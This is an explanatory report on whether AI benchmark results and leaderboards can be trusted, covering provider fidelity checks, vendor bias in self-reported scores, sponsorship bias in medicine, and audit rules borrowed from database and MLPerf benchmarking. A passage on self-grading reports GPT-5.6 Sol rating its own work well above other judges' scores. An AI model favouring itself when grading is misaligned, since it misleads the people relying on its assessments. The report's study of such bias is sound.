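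Artificial Analysis now combines tests of tool calls, expert knowledge and long documents into one accuracy score, which it expresses as a percentage of a reference service's score. Its *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covered 15 providers in October 2026, including these eight.

| Provider | Minutes per task | Cost per task | Accuracy compared with reference | Failed requests |
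|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 0.9 | $0.76 | 92% | 0.7% |
| SambaNova | 3.0 | $0.49 | 99% | 2.2% |
| Groq | 3.7 | $0.32 | 90% | 4.7% |
| Google Vertex | 6.3 | $0.21 | 78% | 0.0% |
| CoreWeave | 11.0 | $0.07 | 100% | 11.9% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 11.2 | $0.35 | 104% | 3.4% |
| Together AI | 16.6 | $0.35 | 81% | 7.3% |
| DeepInfra | 86.0 | $0.09 | 98% | 31.6% |

The extra four points in Bedrock's 104% must come from either chance or a flaw in the reference service, because a copy can't be more faithful than the original. Gaps of that size between other providers therefore mean little, but the 22-point shortfall at Google Vertex is much harder to dismiss.

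Speed doesn't explain the low scores. SambaNova was the second-fastest provider and scored 99%, while the two lowest-scoring providers were middling or slow. The two cheapest providers, however, also had the most failed requests. Speed rankings also depend on the measure. Azure, which is not in the table, ranked fourth on time to finish a task but eighth on time until the answer began.

### Moonshot checks its competitors

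Moonshot releases the weights of its Kimi models and also sells access to them, so it competes with every other company that hosts them. In 2025 it began testing those companies with the K2 Vendor Verifier. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the verifier sends a provider a fixed set of conversations in which the model may call tools. It then compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service.

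The verifier calculates two scores. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls that have the correct form. Trigger similarity measures whether the provider's copy calls a tool on the same occasions as Moonshot's, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2B / (M + P)

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* calculates the similarity between a provider's tool calling and Moonshot's as 2B/(M + P), where M is the number of conversations in which Moonshot's service called a tool, P is the number in which the provider's copy did, and B is the number in which both did. In the results for 15 November 2025, Moonshot's standard service made 1,958 tool calls and Fireworks' copy made 1,703, all in the correct form. Because Fireworks' copy called tools less often, its similarity could not have exceeded 93%, even if Moonshot's service had also called a tool in every conversation where Fireworks' copy did.

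However, a lower score does not necessarily indicate a fault. Moonshot ran the tests at a setting that makes the model choose somewhat randomly among likely words, so two perfect copies will sometimes choose differently. The table gives the similarity of Moonshot's own faster service, Turbo, only as 73% or more.

Moonshot expanded the tool when it released Kimi K2.6. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users had been reporting strange benchmark scores, and many of them came from wrong randomness settings. Moonshot then found widespread differences between its own service and other companies' copies. The new version checks the settings first, then tests images, tool calls and coding. It also runs the AIME 2025 test 32 times, because long answers reveal quantization errors that don't show up in short ones. Moonshot's own service averages 98.4% on that test. The full procedure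 takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia chips each.

Moonshot AI gains if buyers conclude that only its own service can be trusted. It published *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* on the website where it sells access, with a link to its official service beside the link to the tool. The tool judges other providers' tool calls against those of Moonshot's service, so no provider can outscore Moonshot on that measure. If Moonshot's service had a fault, a provider that ran the model properly would appear to be at fault.

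But Moonshot also has a reason to want its competitors to run Kimi well, because a user who tries a faulty copy may blame the model. It says it gives providers early access to new models so that they can test their systems, and it works with the developers of vLLM and other serving software to fix faults in that software. Most of the checks are public, but the coding test is not. A provider that doubts its result can therefore repeat the public checks, or run the released weights on its own hardware and compare Moonshot's service against them.

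### InferenceMAX and the chip makers

SemiAnalysis launched InferenceMAX in October 2025 and renamed it InferenceX the following February. It compares chips and serving software, which largely determine how fast and how cheaply a provider can run a model. In *InferenceMAX™*, Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) thank AMD and Nvidia for supplying chips and engineers, and cloud companies including CoreWeave, Oracle and Together AI for computing power. The chip makers also submitted the settings for their own hardware.

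This arrangement led to a dispute before the launch. Nvidia had included a warm-up phase in its submission for one model to let the software finish preparing before timing began. AMD noticed and asked whether that was allowed, since it hadn't realised it could do the same. Chen and colleagues took the blame for not writing a rule. All sides agreed to ban warm-ups and make the test up to five times as long, which reduces the effect of a slow start. AMD caught the problem because it had engineers working on the project, which a smaller chip company might not have.

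InferenceX is unusually open. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains that every point on the InferenceX charts links to a public record of the run, with the exact settings and full log. The firm keeps the results permanently and the logs for 90 days. Anyone with the same hardware can repeat a test, but tests of the largest systems require a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, so most people who could repeat those tests work for chip makers or their customers.

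SemiAnalysis calls the benchmark independent and vendor-neutral, although it depends on the companies it ranks for more than hardware. Nvidia maintains AIPerf, the program that sends the requests in the newer AgentX test of coding agents. AIPerf's code is public, so AMD can check it for anything that favours Nvidia. OpenAI and Google are among the benchmark's named supporters, and it now covers chips from both.

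Chip makers choose the results that flatter them, even from good data. At its 2026 GTC conference, Nvidia presented a cost chart based on InferenceX results. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* objects that Nvidia chose 4-bit numbers and an aggressive form of multi-token prediction, a technique in which the model drafts several tokens at once. AMD then drew its own chart from the same day's data, with 8-bit numbers and no multi-token prediction. In that chart, AMD's MI355X chip was cheaper than Nvidia's GB300 at speeds above 60 tokens per second per user.

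AMD calls this "equal footing", but its comparison switches off a technique that AMD describes as genuine and uses by default in a milder form. Both charts can be accurate. A buyer would need to know which chart's setup is closer to the system they plan to run, and whether 4-bit numbers are precise enough for their work.

The winner also depends on how much effort engineers have put into each combination of chip and model. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, the MI355X beats the GB300 over part of the range of speeds. Nvidia's older Hopper chips do badly partly because nobody has written code tuned for running Kimi K3 on them. Artificial Analysis faces the same problem in its hardware benchmark, where vendors may submit tuned settings and its staff prepare the rest. It labels each result to show who prepared the settings, and Nvidia submitted those for its B300 and GB300.

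AgentX measures only speed. It imitates the length and timing of real coding sessions but uses synthetic text, and it makes the model keep writing until the output reaches a set length. A system that produced nonsense could score well on this part of the benchmark, so buyers also need a test of fidelity.

### OpenRouter's usage rankings

OpenRouter, the model marketplace, ranks models by how many tokens they process for its customers. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* puts OpenRouter's fee at about 5% of the traffic it handles. It therefore earns more when developers spend more, whichever model they choose. OpenRouter has less reason than a lab to favour one model, but a popular ranking brings it customers, and it earns more per token from expensive models.

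The ranking tends to favour cheap models. In a week ending in late October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 came first with 35.4 trillion tokens, and free versions of two other models were in the top ten. A company can raise its model's rank by offering it for free. Long prompts also raise a model's rank, because OpenRouter counts tokens in both the prompt and the answer. One coding agent request with a typical 140,000-token prompt adds as much to the total as 200 requests from Anyscale's old test.

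OpenRouter explains that its rankings do not measure users, spending or quality, and that some models use more tokens than others. It publishes the daily totals for anyone to reuse, but outsiders can't check them against the underlying requests, which are private. OpenRouter also leaves out requests that customers have chosen to keep out of the rankings.

OpenRouter shows quality scores from Artificial Analysis and Design Arena next to its usage figures, and it runs some tests itself, including GPQA Diamond. It reports each model's median accuracy across providers. The median is a fair summary of the model, but it would hardly change if one provider in five were running a badly damaged copy.

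## Does a commercial stake bias results?

Companies' published scores tend to be slightly higher than independent ones. The gap averages about one point on a well-known science test and about five points across a wider set of benchmarks. Few comparisons separate a company's motives from its test set-up, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from commercial interest. The evidence is better in medicine, where industry-funded studies are about a third more likely than other studies to report a positive outcome.

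### A measure of favouritism

Suppose a company publishes scores for its own system and a rival's, and a third party has tested both. Each system then has a gap between its published score P and its independent score T. Subtracting the rival's gap from the company's own gives a measure of favouritism:

D = (P_own − T_own) − (P_rival − T_rival)

If the company publishes 80% for its own model and 70% for the rival's, and the third party finds 74% and 69%, the gaps are 6 points and 1 point, so D is 5. D also equals the published lead minus the independent lead, here 10 points minus 5, so independent testing would halve the company's claimed lead.

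The subtraction removes anything that shifts every score equally, such as a third party's tighter time limit. It also works when the reference is a common method instead of a third party. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, criticise a Google blog post that compared Gemini Ultra's 90.04% on MMLU, obtained with an elaborate prompting method, with the 86.4% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 using an ordinary prompt containing five solved examples. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. D is therefore 6.3 points, enough to turn a 2.7-point deficit into a 3.6-point lead. According to Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, OpenAI later did something similar on a smaller scale. It listed GPT-4o's score with step-by-step reasoning (88.7%) beside competitors' scores without it, though it mentioned the difference in a caption. Tested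 like the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%.

D can also be positive for innocent reasons. A company usually knows how to get the best from its own model, but an outsider may not. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* cites MiniMax, a Chinese lab that reported a 23-point difference on TAU-bench between its own programming interface and the standard one. An evaluator who used the standard interface could wrongly conclude that MiniMax had exaggerated its score. Differences in computing effort probably explain most of the gap between o3's two scores on FrontierMath. The tasks may also differ, since OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3. A score of 70% on those would fall to 67% if the model failed the other 23.

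The published score may also change. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's reported hallucination rate had dropped from 4.2% to 2% within hours, while the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Anyone calculating D would need to record which version of the post they used.

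Other kinds of bias leave D at zero. If a model has memorised a public test, the third party's score rises along with the company's. A company can also publish accurate scores but leave out the tests on which competitors' models did better.

Companies often don't measure the rival's score in the formula themselves. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that only eight teams had rerun the competing models under one set-up. In 22 reports, some or all of the comparison scores came from other reports. When a company copies the score its rival reported, D measures only how much more one company inflated its own score than the other did, so D is zero if both added five points.

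The third party also needs to be disinterested, and critics often aren't. Cohere, for example, had a stake in Singh and colleagues' dispute with Arena. In the memory dispute, D for Mem0's comparison with Zep is about +18 points using reference scores from Memori Labs and −26 using those from *Leto*, and both sources were promoting competing products.

Finally, D combines four scores and the random error in each. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports that most scores for one family of models had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points across identical runs. If each score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, D would have one of 3 points, so a single comparison could easily show a 5-point bias by chance.

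### Published scores against independent ones

In one of the first broad comparisons with makers' reported scores, Mai and Liang ran 25 models on MMLU, using prompts as uniform as they could manage. The eight closed models all scored lower than their makers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. The 17 models with downloadable weights scored 0.5 points higher than reported on average.

Commercial interest alone can't explain this pattern, since Meta and Alibaba also wanted their open models to look good. Companies may be more careful when anyone can download the model and check, or the prompts may have suited some models better. Claude needed modified prompts, but the three closed models from other companies still fell short by 2.8 points. Independent testers also disagreed. Google reported 71.8% for Gemini Pro, while Mai and Liang found 70.0% and another research team found 65.2%.

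By 2025 the gaps were smaller on at least one test, GPQA Diamond, which has 198 science questions. Epoch AI compared its own scores with developers' scores for one leading model from each developer.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
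| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |

Epoch AI found no statistically significant gap for any model and concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. Its test was too lenient, though. The margin of error it used reflects mainly which questions happen to be in the benchmark, but the developers answered the same questions, so most of that error cancels out. Taken together, the seven gaps average 1.1 points. If there were no real excess, an average at least that far from zero would occur only about 2% of the time. (An eighth model, Mistral Large, is missing from the table because its published score came from a third party.)

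An excess of one point is small, and it largely disappears in comparisons between labs. GPT-5 led Claude Opus 4.1 by 10.8 points in the labs' own figures and by 11.3 in Epoch AI's tests, so D for OpenAI is −0.5.

GPQA Diamond is simple to run, however, and tests of coding agents leave much more room for differences. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a blog post, reports that GPT-5.1 scored 68% on SWE-bench Verified in Epoch AI's harness and 76.3% in OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI has found that changing only the harness can shift GPT-5's score on that benchmark by up to 11%, so a difference in harness could explain the whole gap.

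*Close, But How Close?* (2026), by a fellow in the AI safety research programme SPAR, is the widest comparison. It matched 194 pairs of self-reported and independent scores on 15 benchmarks and found that the self-reported scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 6.6. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese labs. If the pairs are independent, the interval implies that the gaps had a standard deviation of about 11 points. Rerunning a test normally produces far less variation, which suggests that many pairs still differed in model settings or method.

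SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that language models did much of the matching, and lists 27 methodological problems from an audit, including arbitrary rules for outliers. It presents a gap of 0.2 points as "typical" of the average, which seems inconsistent with an average of 5.0. A few very large gaps may be raising the average. The direction of the result is credible, but five points is probably too high an estimate of deliberate or careless inflation.

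Most scores can't be checked against another party's. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected results for 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark and found that 98.2% had results from only one party. Among 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, 94 differed by more than 5%, but the paper doesn't report which party's scores were higher. Where both developers and outsiders had published scores, the developers gave none of the basic settings needed for a rerun, such as the output limit, and the outsiders gave only about 17% of them.

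A larger test should now be possible. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, matched 824 scores from Artificial Analysis to developers' scores for the same models and benchmarks. They were studying how to weight repeated measurements and did not publish the average gap between the two sets of scores, but someone could calculate it from the same data.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested for gaming by estimating models' general ability twice, once from benchmarks that leading labs had reported and once from the rest. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the labs' benchmarks, which the paper describes as a small difference. This is mild evidence against widespread gaming. But the test grouped together all benchmarks on which any leading lab had ever reported a score, so it would not detect one company favouring itself on one test.

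### Companies on their own benchmarks

No published study appears to have examined whether companies rank higher on benchmarks they built than on comparable benchmarks from others. The closest experiments test whether AI models do better on questions written by models from the same company.

*SemVerBench* (2026), a test of rules about software versions, found no significant advantage for models on questions from their own family. GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on its own family's questions than on other families' questions, but Gemini scored 14 points lower on its own. With 60 questions from each family, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more, so it can't rule out a moderate advantage.

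In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests agents on live software tools, models scored on average half a point higher on their own family's tasks than on the others. Individual models ranged from 28 points higher to 19 points lower. GLM-5.1 passed 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the others. It ranked second overall with 50.3%, but without its own family's tasks it would have been level with the third-placed model. A benchmark can therefore be fair on average and still rank one company's model higher than it deserves.

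The results are worse when the models being ranked also do the grading. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) reports significant self-bias when leading models rank one another. *K-Bench* (2026) measures self-bias with the same subtraction as D, which works well in this case because every judge scores every model. GPT-5.6 Sol rated its own work 0.83 points higher than the other judges' scores implied, about twice the gap between first and second place. It was the only judge to rank itself first, and it gave Claude Opus 5 6.40, while the other judges gave it 8.15 and 8.29.

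These experiments tested models, and a company's staff may behave differently. Staff can see which tasks their product fails before deciding what to include, so they could influence the results more. But they may also take more care to be fair.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval is the best-known example of a company publishing a benchmark that a rival won. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as preparing a slide deck or a spreadsheet from a set of files. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

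OpenAI based its published ranking on 220 tasks, five from each occupation. Each of seven models attempted every task three times, and three professionals compared each attempt with a human expert's work without being told which was which, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with 47.6% of its work judged as good as the expert's or better. It did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

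OpenAI seems to have tried to give Claude a fair chance. It ran Claude through Anthropic's app so the model could use a new file-creation feature. It also found that prompting GPT-5 to check its formatting raised that model's win rate by five points, and reported this as a separate experiment.

The comparison was not perfectly blind, because Grok's answers sometimes included its name and graders may have recognised OpenAI's models by their em dashes. Human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. The models also had different tools, so the ranking compares products as much as models. None of this suggests that OpenAI biased the test in its own favour.

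Like Claude's first place on CursorBench and Groq's on Anyscale's leaderboard, this result rules out only the crudest favouritism, because a rival can still win despite a moderate bias. Suppose a rival would come out ahead half the time if the company were unbiased and a fifth of the time if it were biased. Someone who first thought the company equally likely to be biased or unbiased should, after one such result, put the chance that it is unbiased at 71%.

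Even that may be too generous, because companies choose which benchmarks to release. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it has shelved other benchmarks with less welcome results. GDPval was also useful to OpenAI whichever model won, because its main message, that AI models are approaching experts in the quality of their work, helps to sell all of them.

### What medicine has found

Medical researchers can study sponsorship directly because most clinical trial reports declare who paid. In 2012, Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, pooled 48 studies comparing industry-funded research with other research. According to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, the industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome (95% interval 1.21 to 1.44). *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry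 Market Drugs* adds that industry-funded studies were less likely to find harms. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, Cochrane's 2017 update covered 75 studies and more than 8,000 trials and came to much the same result.

That difference may not all be bias, since companies may prefer to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising. The industry-funded studies did not score worse on standard checks for risk of bias. One explanation the reviewers found was that the studies' conclusions were not justified by their data. An AI benchmark could likewise pass a technical audit and still have a misleading headline.

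A sponsor can also influence a trial through design choices made before anyone collects data. Most of these choices have a close equivalent in AI testing.

| Choice in a drug trial | Equivalent in an AI test |
|---|---|
| Comparing the drug with a weak or outdated treatment | Comparing a model with a rival's older version, or only with its own predecessor |
| Giving the competing drug at an unsuitable dose | Giving the rival less time, less reasoning effort or a poor harness |
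| Measuring several outcomes and stressing the best | Running many benchmarks and featuring the ones the company won |
| Leaving an unfavourable trial unpublished | Withholding the scores of weaker variants |

The size of the effect varies a great deal across medicine. Five of 11 studies on surgery found a significant link between sponsorship and positive results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded by industry alone and 80.1% of those with mixed funding. In *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, three of four reviews funded by the artificial sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of 23 others. Four reviews are too few to tell how large that effect is.

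Sometimes studies with a commercial stake report less favorable results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found much larger benefits in the studies without industry money. Preclinical studies come before trials in people, and a company that overestimated a drug's benefits at that stage would lose money on an expensive human trial. AI labs have the same reason to want accurate results from tests they run for their own use.

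The 1.32 figure shouldn't be applied to AI benchmarks, because it describes how often studies reach a positive result, not how many points a score rises. A rival can also rerun a public benchmark in days, while repeating a large drug trial takes years. That should discourage exaggeration on public tests, but not on private ones.

### Rankings and absolute scores

If every company overstated its score by five points, the ranking would still be correct. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, thinks the ranking is the part worth trusting. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) argues that rankings carry over from one dataset to another surprisingly well, while accuracy figures do not. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era model designs from scratch on ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images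 that resembles ImageNet only in size, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken "but not unfixable", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

ImageNot trained every design on the same data, though. Commercial labs choose their own data, can prepare for a particular test and often run it in their own harness. Hardt's argument therefore supports a ranking from one evaluator who tests every model the same way more than it supports a table of scores copied from the companies' announcements. It also helps little when the leading models are nearly tied.

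## What rules would make a vendor's leaderboard checkable?

Database companies and chip makers have long published benchmark results for their own products. The rules for these benchmarks worked best when rivals could challenge a result and a neutral body could remove it. Most rules researchers have proposed for AI leaderboards deal with disclosure, which helps outsiders find a distortion but doesn't oblige anyone to correct it.

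### The database benchmark wars

In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and his colleagues published a benchmark that timed basic operations on several commercial databases. In *The Wisconsin Benchmark*, DeWitt recalls that naming the products set off a series of "benchmark wars" in which each vendor claimed superiority at every new release. The vendors also fixed the weaknesses the test had exposed, and the large gaps between products gradually disappeared. Two later benchmarks each covered only one system, so vendors could ignore them. DeWitt came to think that avoiding named comparisons had been a mistake.

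Oracle's database had done badly on DeWitt's benchmark. DeWitt told eWeek that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, called the head of his department and said, "You have to fire this guy." The university kept him, but Oracle changed its licence to stop customers from publishing benchmark results without permission. Every major competitor except IBM added a similar term, known in the industry as a DeWitt clause. For example, the SQL Server licence reproduced in Brent Ozar's *The DeWitt Clause* requires Microsoft's written approval to publish results. DeWitt and Levine point out in *Not just correct, but correct and fast* that if outsiders couldn't publish results, the results had to come from the vendors.

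Such clauses are still in use. benchANT, which writes about database testing, complains that they are "everywhere" among vector databases, which many AI applications use to search text by meaning. Iterate.ai encountered a similar term from one of the hosting companies it used.

Some vendors have switched to a reciprocal rule. The database blog Small Datum (2020) quotes Amazon's cloud terms, under which a company that tests Amazon's services agrees that Amazon may test its products and publish the results. Databricks, a data-processing company, adopted a similar rule in November 2021 (Olsson and Xin, 2021, *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*), just after publishing a test in which it beat its competitor Snowflake. Snowflake soon replied with its own result, which anyone could repeat for about $300, according to Small Datum (2021). PlanetScale, another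 database company, also requires testers to publish everything needed to replicate their results (Dicken, *Transparency in benchmarking*). AI companies could adopt these terms at almost no cost, though somebody would still have to pay for the tests.

### Disclosure and audits

In the mid-1980s vendors advertised how many simple bank transactions their systems could process per second. In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others anonymously published a stricter test called DebitCredit. A vendor claiming 100 transactions per second had to use a database of 10 million customer accounts, and one claiming 1,000 had to use 100 million, so vendors couldn't shrink the database to fit in fast memory. Their systems also had to finish 95% of transactions within a second, and vendors had to publish the cost of the whole system, including five years of maintenance.

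*Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) reports that nobody enforced these rules and that vendors often left out the inconvenient ones. In August 1988, eight companies formed the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which published its own version of the benchmark, TPC-A, in 1989. Every TPC-A result needed a full disclosure report containing the test data. The council soon added a way to challenge results. An advisory board investigated each complaint and made a recommendation, the member companies voted, and the council removed any result that seriously broke the rules.

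In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option to its database solely to raise its TPC-A results. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules as written, which did not mention such options. The Transaction Processing Performance Council, which ran the benchmark, then banned "benchmark specials", meaning products or features designed mainly to improve a benchmark result and with no corresponding use in real work. It never ruled on Oracle's option, but Oracle withdrew its results by October 1994, four months after the ban took effect. The council also began requiring a certified auditor to approve every result before publication, because removing a bad result later could not undo the advertising based on it.

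Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick closely resembles a benchmark special. A ban on benchmark specials would be harder to apply to a model that Meta had released, because answers that please voters may also please customers.

The audits did not stop all gaming. The best TPC-A result rose from 33 transactions per second to 3,692. Shanley, writing for the council, attributes part of the increase to vendors learning how to play the game. In 2008 DeWitt and Levine, who both worked for Microsoft by then, wrote that rumours of benchmark specials were still common and that customers could almost never reproduce vendors' results. Skilled tuning could explain some of this without any cheating. Vendors could also improve their cost figures by offering discounts.

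An audit can't fix a test that measures too little. According to DeWitt and Levine, the major vendors concentrated on simple transactions for ten years and mostly neglected complex queries. A coding benchmark of short bug fixes could distract AI labs in the same way, even if every score were accurate.

### Review by competitors

MLPerf, managed by the industry consortium MLCommons, is a family of benchmarks that measure how fast hardware and software can train or run AI models. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes two divisions. In the closed division, everyone must use the same model, so that the comparison is between chips or software. In the open division, companies may retrain the model or use a different one. A leaderboard for coding agents could similarly have one division for results from a shared harness and another for results from the labs' own harnesses.

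MLPerf requires competitors to check each other's work. Under its review rules as of 2024, companies submit their code and logs by a common deadline, and each must review at least one other submission. Reviewers have a week to file objections, citing the lines of code and the rule they break. If the review committee can't agree, each company that submitted results has one vote, even on objections to its own entry. The rules describe this as working by "balance of interests rather than by avoiding conflict of interest".

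The method is sensible because a rival has the expertise and the motive to find faults. But the companies may share an interest in lenient rules, and several large ones could outvote a small one. The committee can also excuse minor faults, such as those that affect performance by less than 2%, and its discussions are confidential. For complaints it takes up after publication, MLCommons uses a more conventional safeguard, an investigator with no conflict of interest.

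Companies can still report selectively. In MLPerf's sample timetable, they see a summary of everyone's results on the day of the deadline and have another 19 days to withdraw their own, so a company that comes last can drop out before the public sees the results. Companies can also choose not to take part. HPCwire's *Nvidia Dominates MLPerf Inference, Qualcomm also Shines, Where's Everybody Else?* (2022) reported that Intel had moved to the open division, while IBM advertised its new processor's performance without entering. Participation has since grown, and 27 organisations submitted results in September 2025, a record according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025).

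MLPerf has a useful rule for products that aren't yet on sale. A company can enter one as a "preview", but it must later submit the version customers can get. If that version is slower or never appears, MLPerf marks the preview result invalid. Arena's rule for early releases relies on a written promise and a retest if the released model differs.

MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* also cover advertising. Companies must label a result "unverified" if it has not passed review, and they must state any difference in the number of chips when they compare results. A company that breaks the guidelines has three business days to take the material down, and MLCommons can bar it from future rounds. MLCommons has some power to enforce this because it owns the MLPerf trademark. A similar rule for AI models would have required OpenAI to state in its ExploitGym table that one model had six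 hours and the other had two.

### Limits on private testing

Singh and colleagues proposed five rules for Chatbot Arena. The first would require Arena to permanently publish the score of every variant, including private ones. A company could still release its highest scorer, but readers could estimate how much of its lead was luck. Suppose the variants' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each score has a standard error of 10. The total variance is 400, of which measurement error accounts for 100, so about three quarters of the variance reflects real differences between variants. A variant that scored 40 points above average is then probably about 30 points better than average. Readers can't make this correction if they see only the winner's score.

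The second rule would cap the number of private variants, for example at three per company at a time. In the earlier example of 27 equally good variants, this would cut the winner's expected excess from 20 points to about 8. But a company could still gain the full 20 points by testing 27 variants in nine rounds of three, so a cap on the total number of variants for each released model would work better.

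Another rule, which Singh and colleagues recommend, would have Arena return to a method its own team had proposed for choosing which models to show. The method gives more votes to pairings whose results are still uncertain. By the formula used earlier, another 100 votes reduce the measurement error from 17.4 points to 15.5 for a model that has 400 votes, but by only 0.02 points for a model that has 10,000. The method would reduce the advantage of established models from large labs. It would also send many votes to a company that submitted many new variants, so it needs a cap alongside it.

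Under the remaining two rules, Arena would list every model it retires, which it now does, and would retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models, such as the lowest-scoring 30% of each group. The second rule would be fairer to developers of open models, but if one group were much stronger than another, Arena would have to retire some good models while continuing to test worse ones.

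### An audit trail

Ganhotra proposes a broader rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would also cover companies' internal benchmarks. Whoever published a score would have to publish the following with it:

- how people reviewed the tasks, and which ones they removed
- any details that the tests require but the task descriptions leave out
- what the benchmark's makers did to prevent leaks
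- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if some are cleaner than others.

The second score could change how readers see a model. If a model passes 90% of 400 leaked tasks and 50% of 100 clean ones, its overall score is 82%, which is a poor guide to how it handles new work. Ganhotra cites research by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the coding questions most similar to a model's training data and those least similar. An average over all the questions would hide that gap, though some of it may arise because familiar kinds of question are also easier.

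Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to publish its verdicts on individual SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The rule is weaker for a private benchmark, because the vendor writes the audit trail and outsiders can't compare it with the tasks. The TPC had the same problem with vendors' own reports and eventually required auditors.

### Private questions and a public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private to prevent cheating and making its design public so that others can criticise it. They count the questions, answers and scoring method as content. The design is an account of what the benchmark should measure, with evidence that it does so.

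They compare five examples:

- The makers of the SAT, a US college admissions test, keep current questions secret but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.
- NIST tests face-recognition software on secret images and publishes detailed reports.
- Scale keeps its SEAL questions secret and discloses only broad categories of task.
- Chatbot Arena gets a constant supply of new prompts from its users and has a public scoring formula.
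- HELM, a Stanford University project, publishes almost everything, so labs can train on its questions.

The SAT and NIST's tests come closest to the recommendation. But NIST sells no face-recognition software, so people have reasons to trust its results that would not apply to a vendor's. The case studies illustrate the proposal well, but they don't measure whether a public design reduces bias.

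A vendor-run leaderboard should also publish its scoring method. Truong and colleagues want to hide it because labs can optimise for a known formula, and they cite economic models in which people spread their effort more widely when they are unsure of the weights. But a vendor with secret weights could choose them after seeing the results. Suppose its product scores 80 and 60 on two tests, and a rival scores 70 and 75. With equal weights the rival wins, 72.5 to 70, but the vendor wins if the first test counts for more than 60% of the total.

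Keeping the questions private also takes continual work, because testing a model usually reveals them to its maker, so the operator needs a supply of new ones. Even a score reveals something about the hidden test. Lin, Campos and colleagues (2022) warn in *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks* that every submission to a leaderboard leaks such information.

Suppose someone submits 700 sheets of random answers to a hidden test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions, keeps the sheets that score above 50%, and combines them by taking the most common answer to each question. The combined sheet should score about 59%, even though the submitter has never read a question. Capping submissions therefore helps protect the test as well as limit lucky scores.

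### Commitment before scoring

A vendor can use a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file, to prove that it hasn't changed a secret test. The same file always produces the same hash, and in practice nobody can find a different file that produces it too. If the vendor publishes the hash before testing and reveals the file afterwards, anyone can check that the two match.

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, propose a leaderboard that applies this idea to both tests and models. It would store the hashes on a blockchain, a shared record designed so that no single participant can rewrite it. The process has four steps:

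1. The test's sponsor encrypts the questions, publishes their hash and pays a deposit.
2. Each company publishes a hash of its model and pays a deposit. It can't change the model afterwards, and withdrawing it cancels the score.
3. Several independent computers run the model on each question and record its answers.
4. Auditors grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the system permanently records the combined score.

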